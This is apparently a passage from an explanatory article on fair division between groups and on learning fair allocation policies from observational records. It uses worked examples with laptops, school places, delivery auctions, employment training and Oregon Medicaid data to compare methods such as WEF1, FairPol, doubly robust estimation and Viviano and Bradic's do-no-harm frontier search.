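The five laptops can also be divided between two groups, with Ann in one and Ben and Cara in the other. If Ann gets one laptop and the others get two each, her group has one per member and theirs has two. Without one of their laptops, Ben and Cara would still have 1.5 per member, so the division fails WEF1, although it is EF1 between the three people. If Ann and Ben get two each and Cara gets one, the division satisfies both WEF1 and EF1.

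WEF1 is strict for the employment office with 400 places, 800 men and 200 women. If all members of a group value a place equally and the office fills every place, the only split that passes is 320 places for men and 80 for women, which is 40 per cent of each group. If women get 79 places, they have 0.395 per member, less than the 0.4 men would have after losing one of their 321 places. If women get 81, men have less per member than women would have after losing one place.

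### Fairness to people and to groups together

Group averages can hide how individual members fare, so an authority may want a division to be fair between individuals as well as between groups. Scarlett and colleagues show that neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. Suppose two groups of two people share goods worth 10, 10, 1 and 1. If each person gets one good, the division is fair between individuals even under EFX, but it fails WEF1 if one group gets both 10s. Now suppose a group of two and a group of one share goods worth 10, 1 and 1. If the pair gets the 10 and the single person gets the rest, the division passes WEF1, but one member of the pair has nothing and would envy the single person even if one of that person's two goods were removed.

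Whether the tests can hold together depends on how much people's tastes differ. Scarlett and colleagues treat three cases.

If everyone has the same tastes, an allocation that is EFX between people and WEF1 between groups always exists. One method for finding it first makes one bundle per person, always adding the most valuable remaining good to the bundle worth least. Any two bundles differ by no more than the value of one good. Since everyone agrees on what the bundles are worth, the allocation is fair between individuals no matter who gets which bundle. The method then hands out the bundles from most to least valuable, each time to the group with the fewest bundles per member. With the goods worth 10, 10, 1 and 1, each group gets one good worth 10 and one worth 1.

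If tastes differ between groups but not within them, an allocation can still satisfy both EF1 and WEF1. People pick goods one at a time. Each pick goes to the group with the fewest goods per member, and within that group to a member with the fewest goods. Each person picks once per round, which gives EF1, and groups pick in proportion to their size, which gives WEF1.

If tastes differ within groups, the value of the men's goods to women depends on which woman would get which good. Benabbou and colleagues assume the best assignment. Scarlett and colleagues assume that each good goes to a randomly chosen woman, so a flat worth 10 to one of two women and nothing to the other counts as 5. The picking method is still EF1 between people, but it guarantees only a third of WEF1, meaning that women's average may be as little as a third of the value, per member, that they put on the men's goods after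 ignoring one. This is the weakest guarantee Scarlett and colleagues give, although it covers the most realistic case, and they don't know whether a better fraction is possible.

Even when everyone values the goods identically, EF1 between individuals can conflict with the stricter group test, which requires that a group's envy end whichever one of the other group's goods it ignores. Suppose two groups of two people share goods worth 10, 1, 1 and 1. EF1 requires giving each person one good, so the group without the 10 averages 1 per person. If it ignores the other group's less valuable good, the other group still averages 5, so the envy remains.

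### When the authority uses its own values

A city council may measure housing in floor space or money, while families care about schools or distance from work. Wang and colleagues give the allocator a value u for each item, separate from people's own values, and require that each group receives the same amount per member:

u(B_p) / |G_p| = u(B_q) / |G_q| for every pair of groups.

They call this *centralized group equitability*. It is a form of the equal-utility constraint that uses the allocator's values as the common scale. This makes the constraint easy to check, but a group can count as well served even if its members have no use for the items. Exact equality is often impossible, so Wang and colleagues ignore one item here too and ask when the relaxed condition can hold together with EF1 between individuals.

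This is provably always possible in three cases, and there is a fast method for each. The first is when people all have the same tastes, whatever the allocator's values are; the second is when everyone, including the allocator, ranks the items in the same order; and the third is when the allocator values each item at either 1 or 0, whatever people's tastes are.

In the method for the last case, people first take turns picking from the items that the allocator values, in an order that keeps the groups balanced. They then pick from the remaining items in the reverse order. If Ann picks before Ben in the first phase, she never envies him in that phase, and he envies her by at most her first pick. Ben picks before Ann in the second phase, so each can envy the other in only one phase, by at most one item. If the order stayed the same, Ben could fall behind by one item in each phase.

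Wang and colleagues also consider a max-min objective for the allocator's value per member. They note that maximising the allocator's total value would be pointless, because every division of the items gives the same total.

### Adding a few places

All the methods so far take the number of goods as fixed. *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets* (Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo, 2025) lets it change slightly. Its main example is assigning children to schools, where a city wants to be fair to gender, ethnic and income groups at the same time.

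An example with children and schools arranged in a ring shows why some flexibility is necessary. In a small version, four schools with one place each alternate between good and bad. Four children, alternately from groups A and B, can each attend only the two schools next to them. There are only two ways to place everybody, and in each one group gets both good schools and the other gets neither. In a larger ring, the shortfall grows with the number of children. One extra place at each good school would solve the problem, because every child lives next to a good school.

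Cembrano and colleagues start from an ideal in which children may hold fractions of places, for example half a place at each of two schools. This ideal maximises a fairness objective over all the groups, such as Nash welfare. A program then turns the fractions into whole places in steps. At each step it keeps every group's total utility and every school's enrolment fixed, except where so few fractions remain that rounding them can do little harm. They prove that the program never gets stuck if the permitted deviations are large enough. When each child needs one place, the condition is

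Σ_ℓ 1/(α_ℓ + 1) + 1/(δ + 2) ≤ 1/2.

The sum has one term for each way of grouping the children. The number α_ℓ limits how far a group's total utility may differ from its ideal, in units of the most utility any one member could get from a school place, and δ is the most places any school has to add. Cembrano and colleagues give the figures for one grouping, and the others follow from the condition.

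| Ways of grouping | A group misses its ideal by less than | Extra places per school, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 members' best places | 4 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| One | 5 | 1 |
| Two | 5 | 4 |
| Two | 7 | 2 |
| Three | 8 | 4 |

None of these numbers depends on how many children or schools there are. The city as a whole also needs fewer extra places than you would get by adding up the table's figure for each school. With 50 schools, two genders and five income bands, their bound on the total is 64 places, while adding up 4 places per school would give 200.

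They prove a similar result for weighted envy between groups if all members of a group have the same preferences. If gender is the only grouping, it is enough to allow seven members' worth of envy and three extra places per school. The permitted envy grows with the number of groups but not with the number of children. Procaccia and co-authors (2024) had found that, under a stricter definition of envy, the permitted amount must sometimes grow in proportion to the number of children.

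These guarantees are strong for a group of 1,000 children, but a miss of up to five places could affect almost every member of a group of six. The method also needs flexible capacities. A school can usually add a desk, but the authority with one vacant flat can't offer a second without building it.

### Envy-free and still shut out

In a *reverse auction*, workers bid for a task and the lowest bid wins. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Equity by Design in Task Allocation* that such auctions can be envy-free and still systematically exclude groups whose costs are higher.

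Suppose a city pays for deliveries. Two workers from group A have costs of $40 and $50 per delivery, and two from group B, who live further away, have costs of $70 and $75. The city uses a second-price rule, so the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If everyone bids their true cost, the $40 worker wins every delivery and is paid $50, gaining $10 each time. The workers from group B don't envy the winner, because they would lose $20 or $25 doing the job for $50. The other worker from group A doesn't either, because they would only break even. The allocation is therefore envy-free, even though group B never gets a delivery.

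The envy test does not detect the exclusion because people envy the winner only if they would want the winner's terms, and these terms are bad for anyone with high costs. If the city paid $80, both workers from group B would envy the winner, although they would be no worse off than before.

Zhao and colleagues instead limit the gap between the groups' expected total gains to a chosen amount ε. Their mechanism, GIFTA, splits the workers at random into two sets. It uses one set to estimate each task's cost and the workers' gains if a given group did the task. From these estimates it calculates how often to choose each group to keep costs low within the limit. For each task it then draws a group, and draws a worker in that group from the other set with probability inversely proportional to the worker's bid. If the only two candidates bid $40 and $50, the lower bidder is chosen with probability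 5/9. The payments are designed so that workers do best, on average, by bidding their true costs.

In simulations, GIFTA produced much smaller gaps between groups than the second-price auction, at a modest extra cost. The proof that it stays within the limit holds only as the number of workers grows very large. The limit applies to each group's total gain, so a group of 1,000 and a group of 10 could meet it with equal totals, even though the average member of the smaller group would gain 100 times as much.

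Including group B in this way brings back envy, because a worker whose cost is $70 will not accept less than that, and the group A worker whose cost is $50 would gladly do the same delivery for $70.

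## How is a fair policy learned from records of past decisions?

The methods for sharing flats and school places start from what each person thinks a place is worth. An employment office usually has only files on earlier applicants, and must use them to estimate how each group would fare under an untried rule. Statisticians use the term *off-policy learning* for choosing a new policy from data that an earlier one produced.

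### Why the files mislead

Here are five invented files on women who applied for the computer course. The office's former staff favoured applicants with a school diploma, giving places to one in two women with a diploma and one in three without.

| Woman | Diploma | Chance of a place | Trained | Earnings in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/2 | Yes | $26,000 |
| 2 | Yes | 1/2 | No | $24,000 |
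| 3 | No | 1/3 | Yes | $16,000 |
| 4 | No | 1/3 | No | $15,000 |
| 5 | No | 1/3 | No | $13,000 |

Each file shows what happened under only one decision, so nobody knows what the second woman would have earned with the course. The trained women averaged $21,000 and the untrained women $17,333, so the course appears to raise earnings by about $3,700. But half of the trained women had diplomas, compared with a third of the untrained women, and women with diplomas earn more regardless of training. Comparing only women with the same education gives a gain of $2,000, both for those with diplomas and for those without.

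The former staff may also have discriminated. If they turned women away more often than equally qualified men, the files contain few trained women, and estimates for women are less certain. An analyst can still correct for this if the files record gender. Discrimination by employers is harder to correct, because if employers underpay trained women, the course appears to do little for women, and a policy that maximises earnings will send the places to men. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, add that bias affects how people collect data and define variables, so a program that learns from the data can perpetuate the injustice.

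Deleting gender from the files does not solve the problem, because other entries are correlated with it. Bearth and colleagues learned rules for assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to courses, with four sensitive groups defined by gender and nationality. They measured the association between a person's group and course on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.459 when the rule could use gender and nationality, and still 0.266 when the rule could use only age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree.

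### Three assumptions

An analyst can recover group utilities from such files under three assumptions. *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome is the one the person would have under the recorded decision, or Y = Y(A), where A is 1 if the person got a place and 0 if not. This fails if "computer course" covers both a good school and a bad one.

*Overlap* means that people of every kind had some chance of each decision:

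0 < P(A = 1 | X = x, S = s) < 1.

If the former staff never trained women without diplomas, the records don't show how the course affects such women. Bearth and colleagues split 64,262 Swiss records into three samples and dropped between 7 and 10 per cent of each because of this problem.

The third assumption is *no unmeasured confounding*. Among people in the same group with the same recorded characteristics, the old decision must be unrelated to what they would earn with or without a place. In symbols, Y(0) and Y(1) are independent of A given X and S. Viviano and Bradic make the same assumption. A lottery for places makes it true by design, but it may fail when staff choose applicants using information they don't record.

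The order of events can also bias the estimates. In the Swiss records, people with good prospects often found work before a caseworker could assign them to a course. Counting them as untrained would make the courses look less effective than they were. Bearth and colleagues therefore predicted a start date for each untrained person and kept only those still unemployed on that date.

### Three estimates of the same number

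Suppose the office wants to know the average outcome for women if it trained all of them. Let μ₁(x,s) and μ₀(x,s) be the expected outcomes of people with characteristics x in group s, with and without a training place, and let π_b(x,s) be their chance of getting a place under the old policy.

*Outcome regression* predicts earnings under the new policy for every woman and averages the predictions. Each woman's score is

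ψ_OR = π·μ₁ + (1 − π)·μ₀,

where π is her chance of a place under the new policy. The files suggest $26,000 for a trained woman with a diploma and $16,000 for one without, so the estimate is (2 × $26,000 + 3 × $16,000)/5 = $20,000.

*Inverse propensity weighting* uses no predictions. It keeps the files in which the old decision matches the new policy and gives more weight to decisions that were unlikely:

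ψ_IPW = w·Y, where w = π/π_b for a trained person and (1 − π)/(1 − π_b) for an untrained one.

Only the first and third women had places. Their weights are 2 and 3, so the estimate is again (2 × $26,000 + 3 × $16,000)/5 = $20,000. The method also works for rules that no office has followed. If the office trained only women without diplomas, the second and third files would count, and the estimate for women would be (2 × $24,000 + 3 × $16,000)/5 = $19,200. The method's weakness is that it gives rare decisions very large weights. If the staff had trained one woman in 50, one file would stand for 50 women.

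The *doubly robust* method starts from the prediction and corrects it with the weighted error in each file:

ψ_DR = ψ_OR + w·(Y − μ_A).

Suppose the analyst ignores diplomas when predicting earnings, and so predicts $21,000 for every trained woman. The first woman earned $5,000 more than that and the third $5,000 less, so the correction is (2 × $5,000 − 3 × $5,000)/5 = −$1,000, which brings the estimate back to $20,000. If the analyst instead ignores diplomas when working out each person's chance of having been trained, everybody appears to have had a 2/5 chance.

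| What ignores diplomas | Outcome regression | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Predicted earnings | $21,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Old chances | $20,000 | $21,000 | $20,000 |
| Both | $21,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |

The doubly robust estimate is wrong only when both the outcome model and the propensity model are wrong. Averaging the scores separately over women and men estimates V_s for each group.

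This protection is a large-sample property and may matter less in practice. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) examines treatments for people with both HIV and hepatitis C and finds that doubly robust scores do not appear to improve welfare there. According to those scores, every patient who cleared hepatitis C spontaneously would have done best with the least effective treatment or none, which the paper describes as almost impossible. Bearth and colleagues chose outcome regression for their Swiss rules because it had produced better policies in several published simulations.

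### FairPol

Frauen and colleagues built a method called FairPol on these estimates and published the final version in 2024. Each of its two steps uses *neural networks*, adjustable formulas that a computer fits to data.

The first step, which is for action fairness, turns each person's characteristics into a *representation*, a short list of numbers (two, five or ten in the experiments) that should carry no information about the person's group. A policy that sees only the representation then cannot treat the groups differently. The representation should still help to predict outcomes, so that the policy can choose good actions.

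Three networks produce it. The first computes the representation from the characteristics, without the sensitive attribute. The second predicts the outcome from the representation, and the third predicts the person's group from it. The computer adjusts the first two networks to make

L_Y + γ·L_conf

as small as possible. L_Y is the average squared error of the outcome predictions. L_conf is smallest when the third network gives every group the same probability, so that its output is no better than a guess. The computer then adjusts the third network to predict people's groups as accurately as possible from the new representation, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times. Each time the third network picks up a new clue to group membership, the next adjustment of the first network tends to remove it. This back-and-forth is called *adversarial* training.

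The number γ, which was 0.5 in the main experiments, controls how much predictive accuracy the analyst gives up to hide group membership. At the extreme, the representation contains no information and the policy gives everyone the same chance.

In the second step, another network takes the representation and returns a chance of receiving the action. The computer fits it to maximise one of three quantities, using any of the three estimates:

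- V̂(π), the estimated average for everyone, if action fairness is enough;
- V̂(π) − λ·max |V̂_s(π) − V̂_s′(π)|, which penalises the largest gap between two groups;
- min V̂_s(π), the lowest estimated group utility, for max-min fairness.

The middle version replaces the equal-utility constraint with a penalty on the utility gap, weighted by λ. An official who will accept a gap of at most α has to try several values of λ until the gap falls within that limit. An office that is allowed to use gender can skip the first step and give the policy network everything in the file.

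### Why small groups make the estimates worse

Training picks the policy with the best estimate, and that estimate may be high by luck. Frauen and colleagues limit how much luck can contribute. For the population average, with probability at least 1 − p, every policy π in the class satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − 2CK·(R_n + √(8 ln(2/p)/n)).

Here n is the number of files, C is the largest size an outcome can have, and K depends on the estimator. R_n measures how easily the class of policies can fit random noise, and for neural networks it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

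For the lowest group utility, the error term has much the same form, but Frauen and colleagues divide it by ν, the smallest group's share of the population. For the gap penalty, they multiply it by (2 + ν)/ν, which corresponds to λ = 1. The error term is therefore multiplied by 5 and 11 respectively if women are a fifth of the applicants, and by 20 and 41 if they are a twentieth. An office can have plenty of files to estimate the overall average but far too few for the criterion it cares about.

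FairPol's bound is larger for smaller groups because they have fewer files. For a group with a fifth of the applicants, the bound is five times as large as for everybody. If earnings are equally varied, though, the standard error of the group's average is only a little over twice that of the overall average, so the bound is more pessimistic than ordinary sampling error. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, proves a bound for the worst of k groups that grows in proportion to √(k ln k). For ten equal groups, the factor is about 4.8, compared with 10 for FairPol.

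Mandal's method scores a group by how much better the policy serves it than the opposite decisions would. A poor group can score well on this measure, so the group it treats as worst-off may not be the worst-off group in Rawls's sense.

The constant K, which multiplies the penalty for small groups, depends on the estimator and the old policy. Let η be the smallest probability the former staff gave anyone of receiving either decision. K is 1 for outcome regression, 1/(2η) for inverse propensity weighting and (1 + η)/η for the doubly robust estimate. At η = 0.05 these are 1, 10 and 21. The bounds make outcome regression look better than it should because they treat μ₁, μ₀ and π_b as known. In practice the analyst estimates them, often from few files on the smallest group. Mandal's bound includes this estimation error, broken down by the number of files on each group.

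### Simulated loans

Frauen and colleagues first tested FairPol on 3,000 simulated loan applications, using 80 per cent for training and the rest for evaluation. One applicant characteristic, comparable to a credit score, was unrelated to the sensitive group. The other, comparable to income, fell in a different range for each group and so revealed the group. These are the average results over five runs with outcome regression, multiplied by ten as in the paper.

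| Policy | Everyone | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimum | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| FairPol, action fairness only | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| FairPol, gap penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| FairPol, max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

FairPol's first step reduced the gap in approval rates between the groups, as intended, from about 24 percentage points under the unrestricted policy to about 2. But it also removed almost all of the policy's value for group 0 and left group 1's unchanged. Adding max-min fairness brought group 0's value back up to 0.73.

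However, group 0 had 0.74 under the unrestricted policy. These figures contradict the claim in both the 2023 preprint and the published paper that max-min FairPol achieves a higher worst-case value than the unrestricted policy. In the published paper's appendix, a repeat with ten runs gave 0.74 for the unrestricted policy and 0.73 or 0.74 for max-min. No method could have done better, because with unlimited loans the unrestricted optimum is already max-min fair. Max-min fairness repaired the harm from action fairness by halving group 1's utility.

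The max-min result hardly varied, coming to 0.73 with each of the three estimators and with 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 records. The gap penalty's results varied much more. Group 0 got 0.61 with outcome regression but 0.32 with inverse propensity weighting and 0.34 with the doubly robust estimate, and the last two varied by about 0.17 from run to run.

Those experiments used the true outcome functions and old approval chances, which Frauen and colleagues knew because they had written the simulation. When they estimated both instead, the max-min results barely changed, but outcome regression with action fairness alone fell from 1.02 to 0.88 overall.

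Another difficulty is that a group's measured utility may not reflect its members' welfare. Frauen and colleagues suggest that the simulated outcome could be the lender's profit. A "group utility" is then what the lender earns from a group, and raising the lowest group utility need not make any borrower better off.

### Health insurance in Oregon

The second test used records from Oregon, where a 2008 lottery offered low-income, uninsured adults the chance to join Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Frauen and colleagues used data on 24,646 participants and treated gender as the sensitive attribute. The outcome was out-of-pocket medical spending over six months, with lower spending counted as higher utility. They used the doubly robust estimate and set λ to 0.3. The table gives averages over five runs.

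| Policy | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.137 | 0.101 | 0.165 |
| Action fairness only | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.160 |
| Gap penalty | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.160 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.131 | 0.100 | 0.157 |

The pattern resembles the one in the simulation, but the differences are very small. The men's figure fell from 0.101 under the unrestricted policy to 0.093 under action fairness, and was 0.100 under max-min fairness. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.006 under action fairness and 0.011 under max-min fairness. With five runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.006, only slightly less than the 0.007 gain. The runs also share the same participants, so this error doesn't include the variation due to who took part.

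In this test, the gap penalty left every group's utility unchanged to three decimal places, but it reduced action fairness. The correlation between gender and the recommended chance of insurance rose from 0.015 to 0.067.

The lottery does not protect these estimates from confounding either, because the action in the analysis is signing up for Medicaid, and lottery winners could choose whether to sign up. Those expecting large medical bills had more reason to. Besides gender, the analysis adjusts for age, language, earlier emergency visits, the week of signing up and the number of people who signed up together, but not for other differences in health. Treating the offer of Medicaid as the action would have avoided most of this problem.

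### Readable rules and fairness at equal characteristics

A neural representation is hard to explain to a rejected applicant, so Bearth and colleagues pursue the same goal of action fairness with a *policy tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. They first replace each characteristic with the person's rank within their own group, so a woman at the 33rd percentile of women's earnings counts the same as a man at the 33rd percentile of men's. They then search for the best tree using these ranks and convert each cutoff back into money or years, separately for each group.

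The outcome was months in employment over the 31 months after a course began.

| Rule | Months employed | Association between group and course |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Computer course for everybody | 17.87 | 0 |
| Best tree using gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree built on ranks | 17.88 | 0.087 |

Fairness worsens the outcome by 0.03 months, or about a day. But sending everyone on the computer course is perfectly action-fair and worsens it only slightly more, so fairness could not have made much difference to the outcome in this example. None of the rules limits assignments to the number of places available. The rank tree puts 87 per cent of people on computer courses, whereas caseworkers had put 1.4 per cent there.

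Ranking each characteristic separately leaves some information about the group in their combination, which helps explain why the tree's association is not zero. That association is higher than the caseworkers'. The translated tree also has different cutoffs for women and men, so discrimination law may forbid it.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, seek fairness in both decisions and outcomes. They compare women and men with the same recorded characteristics, so the overall averages for women and men may still differ. They prove that a policy can be exactly fair in both ways only if, at every set of characteristics, neither group does better than the other under both possible decisions.

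Suppose that among people with a certain education, women earn $1,000 more than men on average if trained and $3,000 less if not. Training three quarters of each group makes their average earnings equal, because 0.75 × $1,000 = 0.25 × $3,000. If men earn more in both cases, as in the employment office's town, no training rate applied to both groups can do so.

When exact fairness is impossible, Bian and colleagues consider the policies for which unequal decisions and unequal outcomes cannot be reduced without increasing the other, and choose the one with the best outcomes. They tested this on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, with a limit of 179 places. About 22 per cent would go on to work in start-ups under their policy, compared with 23 per cent under a policy without fairness constraints. The measure of unequal decisions fell from 0.68 to 0.09, and the measure of unequal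 outcomes fell from 0.12 to 0.06. These estimates are rough because only about 90 of the applicants were women.

### When the files leave something out

All of these results assume that the files record everything that affected both the old decisions and the outcomes. Suppose four in every nine women without a diploma are unusually determined. These women average $18,000 and the other five average $12,000, whether or not they take the course. The former staff noticed determination but did not record it, and they trained two of every four determined women and one of every five others.

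The three trained women average $16,000 and the six untrained women $14,000, just as in the five files. Every method above estimates a gain of $2,000, even though the course has no effect. More files would not correct this error, but they would make the analyst more confident in the estimate.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, list FairPol among the methods that assume this away. Without the assumption, an analyst can only put limits on a policy's value, and needs a guess about how strong the hidden influence is. Write e(x) for the recorded chance of treatment and e(x,u) for the true chance given the hidden factor u. The guess is a number Γ ≥ 1 such that

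1/Γ ≤ [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] · [(1 − e(x,u))/e(x,u)] ≤ Γ.

If Γ = 1, no hidden factor affected who got a place. In the example, the recorded odds of getting a place are 1 to 2, while the true odds are 1 to 1 for determined women and 1 to 4 for the rest. Both true odds differ from the recorded odds by a factor of two, so a hidden factor with Γ = 2 is enough to make a worthless course look worth $2,000.

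Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the worst value a policy could have under a given Γ and choose the policy with the best worst-case value. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also chooses policies by their worst-case welfare. The analyst cannot determine the right Γ from the files and has to set it from knowledge of the field or a rule of thumb. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) uses similar guesses to report a range of outcomes for each policy instead of one figure.

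Hidden influence harms fairness between groups most when it differs by group. Suppose the computer course really raises men's earnings by $3,000, but the women's apparent $2,000 gain arises only because staff chose determined women, who would have earned more anyway. A max-min planner who trusts the files gives all 200 women places, expecting their average to rise from $18,000 to $20,000. It stays at $18,000, and 200 men each miss a $3,000 gain.

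This problem doesn't affect action fairness, because an official can check it by counting who gets places. It does affect the equal-utility constraint, since two groups with equal estimated utilities may have different real ones. It also affects counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would be the same if the person had belonged to another group. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) shows how the guarantees of counterfactual fairness weaken as unmeasured confounding grows.

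Hess and colleagues set no fairness criterion, but their limits would work well with max-min fairness. The planner would calculate each group's worst-case utility and choose the policy that maximises the lowest. An equal-utility constraint is harder to guarantee, because the largest possible gap is between one group's best case and the other's worst, and even a modest Γ can make that gap wide.

Sometimes the records lack the sensitive attribute itself. Hess and colleagues give the example of race, which may affect a patient's access to treatment but is typically missing from medical records. An analyst with such records cannot remove the bias from the estimates or calculate each group's utility.

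## Should efficiency or fairness come first?

After an office has estimated each group's utility under every policy it could follow, it still has to choose one, and the policy with the highest average utility is seldom the fairest. Researchers have proposed three ways to prioritise efficiency and fairness. The office can limit unfairness and maximise average welfare within that limit. It can consider only policies on the Pareto frontier and choose the least unfair. Or it can find the fairest policies and choose the one with the highest welfare.

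These can lead to quite different rules at the invented employment office, which has 400 places for 800 men and 200 women. A place adds $3,000 to a man's earnings and $2,000 to a woman's, and men earn $2,000 more than women to begin with. Suppose the office measures unfairness by the gap between men's and women's average earnings.

| Order of priority | Women trained | Men trained | Gap | Everyone's average |
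|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a gap of at most $500 | 200 | 133 | $500 | $20,400 |
| Smallest gap on the Pareto frontier | 200 | 200 | $750 | $20,600 |
| Highest average among policies with the smallest gap | 200 | 0 | $0 | $20,000 |

Under the $500 limit, the office leaves 67 places empty because training more men would widen the gap. A looser limit of $1,000 lets it fill every place, with about 182 women and 218 men, and the overall average is $20,618.

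*Learning to be fair* (2024) observes that machine learning researchers have largely tried to make algorithms fair by equalising decisions, outcomes or error rates across race or gender groups. FairPol takes a softer approach, penalising the gap between groups instead of setting a strict limit on it.

### First do no harm

Viviano and Bradic object that a limit on unfairness can leave both groups worse off than they need to be. In the table, the $500 limit hurts only men, since every woman already has a place, but the 67 empty places still help nobody. They borrow the medical maxim "first do no harm". Between two policies, their planner prefers one that is better for one group and no worse for the other, however unfair it is. If neither policy is better in that sense, the planner prefers the less unfair one. They have in mind health and welfare programmes, with outcomes such as health, earnings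 or success at school, and think few planners would lower everybody's health to make it more equal.

In this method, the planner states a measure of unfairness, and the search for the least unfair policy on the frontier determines the weights on women's and men's welfare. The planner therefore never has to announce those weights, which would be hard to justify to the public.

The name "efficiency first" is slightly misleading, because efficiency here means only that no group could gain without another losing. Once a policy is on the frontier, its total welfare no longer matters. The frontier policy in the table has a lower average than the office would get with a $1,000 limit ($20,600 against $20,618), but it has a smaller gap. Viviano and Bradic prove that their policy is never more unfair than one that maximises a weighted sum of the groups' welfare, whatever the weights. They also prove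 that it is never more unfair than the best policy under a limit, if that best policy is itself on the frontier.

### Searching the frontier

To find this policy from records, Viviano and Bradic first estimate each group's welfare with doubly robust scores. The computer then works through an evenly spaced set of weights between 0 and 1, about as many as the square root of the number of records (18 for 335 people). For each weight α_j it finds M_j, the highest value that any permitted rule achieves for

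α_j · Ŵ_w(π) + (1 − α_j) · Ŵ_m(π),

where Ŵ_w and Ŵ_m are the estimated gains of women and men. Last, it looks for the rule with the lowest estimated unfairness, considering only rules whose weighted sum comes to at least M_j − λ/√n for one or more of the weights. Here n is the number of records and λ is a small number that the analyst sets.

The last step avoids listing the frontier, which may be impossible because many rules, sometimes infinitely many, can tie for the highest weighted sum. But checking whether a given rule reaches M_j is easy. The allowance λ/√n accounts for sampling error in the estimates M_j, which could otherwise exclude the policy that is truly the fairest on the frontier.

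The search is a *mixed-integer* optimisation problem, meaning that some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each person records whether the rule would treat them, and one for each weight records whether the rule comes close enough to M_j at that weight. At least one of the weight variables must be "yes". Standard software solves such problems exactly, though in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of records. If the analyst stops the software early, it reports how far its answer could be from the best one, and Viviano and Bradic show that the guarantee on unfairness weakens by just that amount.

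The guarantee concerns *regret*, meaning here how much more unfair the learned policy is than the least unfair policy on the true frontier. With probability at least 1 − 2γ, the regret is at most

c · (√v + √ln(2/γ)) / √n,

where c does not depend on n, and v measures how flexible the permitted rules are. Four times as many records halve the bound. It holds when unfairness is the gap between the groups' treatment rates, the gap between their gains, or the incentive to misreport one's group. For treatment rates, Viviano and Bradic also prove that no method can promise a faster improvement than 1/√n.

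Counterfactual envy, which compares women's outcomes with those they would have with the men's characteristics and under the men's rule, is harder to estimate. The analyst must predict outcomes for women with a mix of characteristics that actual women do not have, and errors in those predictions carry over directly to the envy estimate. The regret then shrinks only as fast as the model's prediction error. If that error falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, as is common for flexible models, halving the regret takes 16 times as many records.

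### The student awards

Viviano and Bradic applied the method to 335 finalists, about 26 per cent of them women, for an entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates in North America. The outcome is whether a finalist worked in a start-up after the programme ended, and the planner can make at most 150 awards. Each rule scores applicants on their characteristics, and everyone above a cutoff gets an award. In the first specification, the characteristics are years to graduation, years of entrepreneurial experience, the start-up's region, the student's major and the school's rank.

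The table gives the estimated share of each group who would work in a start-up. The figures for everyone weight women at 26.6 per cent, their share of the finalists.

| Rule | Women | Men | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.300 | 0.104 |
| Least counterfactual envy on the frontier | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.300 | 0.104 |
| Most equal award rates on the frontier | 0.433 | 0.208 | 0.268 | 0.225 |
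| Highest average, rule may not use gender | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| As above, and women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.283 | 0.066 |

The envy-minimising policy gives each group the same welfare as the utilitarian optimum. Viviano and Bradic attribute this to a frontier made up of separate points. With 335 people and yes-or-no rules, a range of weights leads to the same awards. The utilitarian weight on women is 0.266 and the weight found by the envy search is 0.384, yet the results are identical.

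In this case the fairness step changed nothing, because the search found no policy on the estimated frontier with less envy than the utilitarian optimum. That optimum may still involve envy. Since 0.266 gives the same result as 0.384, 0.384 shouldn't be read as the value the method assigns to women's welfare.

The gender-blind rule cuts the gap between women and men from 0.104 to 0.003 and lowers the overall average by only 0.014. Among 89 women and 246 men, that is roughly 8 fewer women and 3 more men in start-ups. Viviano and Bradic plot the frontier for each family of rules and conclude that the restricted families lead to dominated policies, where both groups could do better. But no rule in the table does better than the gender-blind one for both groups, because no other rule gives men as much as 0.285. The evidence against the last rule in the table is clearer, since the unrestricted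 optimum is better for both women (0.376 against 0.331) and men (0.272 against 0.265).

All of these differences are uncertain. With 89 women, the standard error of a share near 0.376 is about 0.05, which is more than half the difference between women's results under the unrestricted rule and under the gender-blind rule.

The second specification uses only the interviewer's score and the school's rank, and the envy search does change the policy. Women's share rises from 0.351 to 0.372 and men's falls from 0.235 to 0.195, which widens the gap between the groups. The average falls from about 0.266 to 0.242, a bigger loss than the gender-blind rule caused in the first specification. A planner concerned about the gap would consider the new policy worse, but the do-no-harm rule permits it because women gain.

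Viviano and Bradic also ran 100 simulations, with samples of 600 applicants modelled on these records. They measured unfairness as men's award rate minus women's. Under the utilitarian rule, with awards based on a simple linear probability, men's rate was 25.6 percentage points higher. Under the do-no-harm rule, women's rate was 33.5 points higher. Because the measure can be negative, a larger lead for women always counts as fairer, and the "least unfair" policy overshot equality. An official who wanted equal rates would have to use the absolute difference, which the method also allows.

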